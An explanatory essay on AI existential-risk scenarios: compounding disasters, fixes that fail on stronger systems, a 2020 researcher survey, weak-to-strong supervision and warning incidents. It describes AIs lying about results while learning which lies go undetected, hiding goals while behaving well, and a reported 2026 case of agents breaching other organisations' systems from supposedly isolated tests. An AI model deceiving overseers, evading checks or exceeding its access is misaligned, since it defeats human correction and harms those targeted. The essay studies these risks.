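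Gradual disasters don't need a final takeover by capable AIs. In a variant Martin calls "Compounding Disasters", an AI adviser misleads a government into terrible policies, and autonomous weapons attack cities before anyone can destroy the weapons. Each disaster leaves people less able to handle the next, so fairly mediocre AIs can eventually take control. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) similarly distinguishes abrupt, "decisive" catastrophes from "accumulative" ones, in which smaller, connected disruptions gradually push society past critical thresholds.

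### Fixes that work for a while

If people have years to respond, much of the danger depends on whether ordinary fixes work. When an AI misbehaves, its developers can retrain it, watch it more closely or reward it differently. Martin asked how much these fixes would help.

If the fixes always work, people can correct each AI in turn and nothing terrible happens. If they never work, many accidents will happen and people won't be able to keep them from happening again, so governments may well stop the technology before it becomes powerful enough to take over. Martin thought the worst case was in between, where the fixes work on weak AIs but fail on strong ones.

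Suppose a company catches its AI lying about its results in one of every hundred tasks. The company punishes these lies, and the rate it detects falls to one in ten thousand. The AI may have become honest, which would solve the problem, or it may have only learned which lies people catch. The company would see the same rate in both cases, so it would feel just as safe in the second and would trust the AI with more important work.

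Martin thought existing methods pointed towards this middle case, because developers mostly train AI to do what looks good to human judges. He was much less sure how often training would produce AIs with unrelated goals, or how capable those AIs would need to be to hide their goals. Competent fixes could then make the final outcome worse by preventing the small accidents that might have persuaded people to stop.

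A slower takeoff gives people more time, but that helps only if they can agree on what to do with it. One commenter on Adamczewski's paper was fairly confident that a takeoff lasting 200 years would be slow enough to be safe, but less sure about anything faster. The commenter imagined decades of worsening accidents, with some countries banning the research and others speeding it up in the belief that smarter AI would help solve the problem.

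### What safety researchers expected in 2020

Clarke, Carlier and Schuett (2021), in *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, asked researchers which of these dangers they found most likely. In August 2020 they wrote to 135 people at organisations that work on AI safety and governance, including MIRI, Open Philanthropy and AI Impacts, as well as some independent researchers. They received 75 replies. Participants imagined that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and divided 100 percent of the probability among the possible causes.

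| Cause of the catastrophe | Average share |
|---|---|
| A superintelligence, in some version of the brain-in-a-box scenario | 16% |
| *What failure looks like*, part 2 | 16% |
| *What failure looks like*, part 1 | 18% |
| War or misuse of AI | 26% |
| Something else | 25% |

The shares add up to 101 percent because of rounding. The two gradual scenarios together got about twice the share of the brain-in-a-box scenario. If you thought there was a 10 percent chance of an AI catastrophe and accepted these averages, the brain-in-a-box scenario would account for only 1.6 percentage points of it. Ruling that scenario out and changing nothing else would leave most of the risk.

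The survey doesn't support much stronger conclusions than this. It recommends taking its results "with a grain of salt", partly because the scenarios overlap. At least a few of the people who chose "something else" described a variation on one of the listed scenarios. The participants also worked for organisations that exist largely because people worry about AI, and they answered more than two years before the release of GPT-4.

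Surveys of wider groups have their own problems. According to *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, Müller and Bostrom surveyed 550 people between 2012 and 2014, and those in speculative fields such as the philosophy of AI put the chance of an existential catastrophe at about 20 percent, compared with about 7 percent for ordinary technical researchers. People who found the question silly may not have replied. In a larger survey by AI Impacts, the median machine learning researcher seemed to put the risk of extinction from human-level AI at 5 to 10 percent. But that figure covers every way extinction could happen, so we can't tell from it whether these researchers expected a jump.

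### Whether weaker AI can check stronger AI

A jump matters for safety research mainly because many proposed methods depend on AI capabilities increasing in small steps, such as Martin's idea of having weaker AIs supervise a slightly stronger one.

Suppose an AI can reliably check another that is up to 10 percent more capable. Reaching an AI a hundred times as capable as the first then takes 49 steps. If one new AI is three times as capable as the last, it skips about twelve of those steps, and the old AI can't reliably check it. People would have to get its goals right the first time, with methods that don't rely on supervision by something slightly weaker.

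Smooth progress keeps the method available but doesn't guarantee that it works. If the whole progression takes eight months, each of the 49 checks has to be finished in about five days. And if each step has a 1 percent chance of introducing a mistake in the AI's goals that nobody corrects, there is a 39 percent chance of at least one such mistake by the end. Whether the method works therefore depends on the size of the steps, how long the checks take, and whether later checks can catch earlier errors.

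Martin concluded that calendar time matters more than whether progress is smooth, although jumps also tend to make everything faster. A reader disagreed, arguing that jumps determine which kinds of safety research will work at all. The reader thought the time available makes little difference to what researchers should study, though it may matter more to governments. The arithmetic above suggests that both matter.

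Lessons from earlier systems may also stop applying after a jump. *takes on takeoff* gives this the most weight among its reasons to care about jumps. If the new AI works differently, research on earlier systems may not transfer, and years of success with them could make people overconfident about the new one. For much the same reason, Byrnes is pessimistic about getting AI to do the safety research before the new kind of AI he describes arrives.

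This could happen without a jump in anything people usually measure. The same list includes the possibility that a technique that failed in small models starts working once models are large enough. Many laboratories would discover this at about the same time, so none would pull far ahead. But the new models might learn to pursue goals in a way that earlier models didn't, and existing safety methods might fail at every laboratory at once. So even if no project leaps ahead of the world, it doesn't follow that safety methods will carry over.

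### Whether warnings come first

People who expect smooth progress usually hope that weaker AIs will cause smaller accidents before stronger ones can cause a catastrophe. A jump could leave no time between the two. But even with smooth progress, there might be very few warnings, because AIs that become good at long-term planning early on might all behave well and wait, like the one Yudkowsky imagined. Any accidents that did happen might also do enough damage to make governments less able to respond.

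In 2026, leading laboratories disclosed that their own AI agents had got into other organisations' computer systems without permission, in some cases during tests that were meant to be isolated. People could see the danger in real incidents, and none of these agents came close to taking over the world. So at least some warnings have come before a catastrophe, as people who expect gradual progress predicted.

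The laboratories also responded to the warnings by pausing some of their training and testing, and one shelved a model it had planned to release. This counts against the more pessimistic gradual stories, in which competition is too fierce for anyone to stop. But one pause lasted only a couple of weeks, and the companies mostly decided for themselves when it was safe to continue. People behave the same way in Christiano's story of repeated fixes. Nobody can tell from the outside whether the new safeguards have changed what the agents try to do or have only closed the routes they used last time.

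In at least one case, the targeted organisation reported the attack before the laboratory had worked out that its own agents were probably responsible. This is worrying for any plan that relies on developers to notice warnings, because a superintelligence would be far better at hiding than these agents were.

A pause also sets a company back further as progress speeds up. Leads are now so short that a company that stops for two months while its rivals continue will usually lose first place, but at today's pace it would fall behind by only two months of ordinary progress. In an eight-month takeoff, the same pause would take up a quarter of the time between human-level AI and superintelligence, so the company would have much more reason to skip it.
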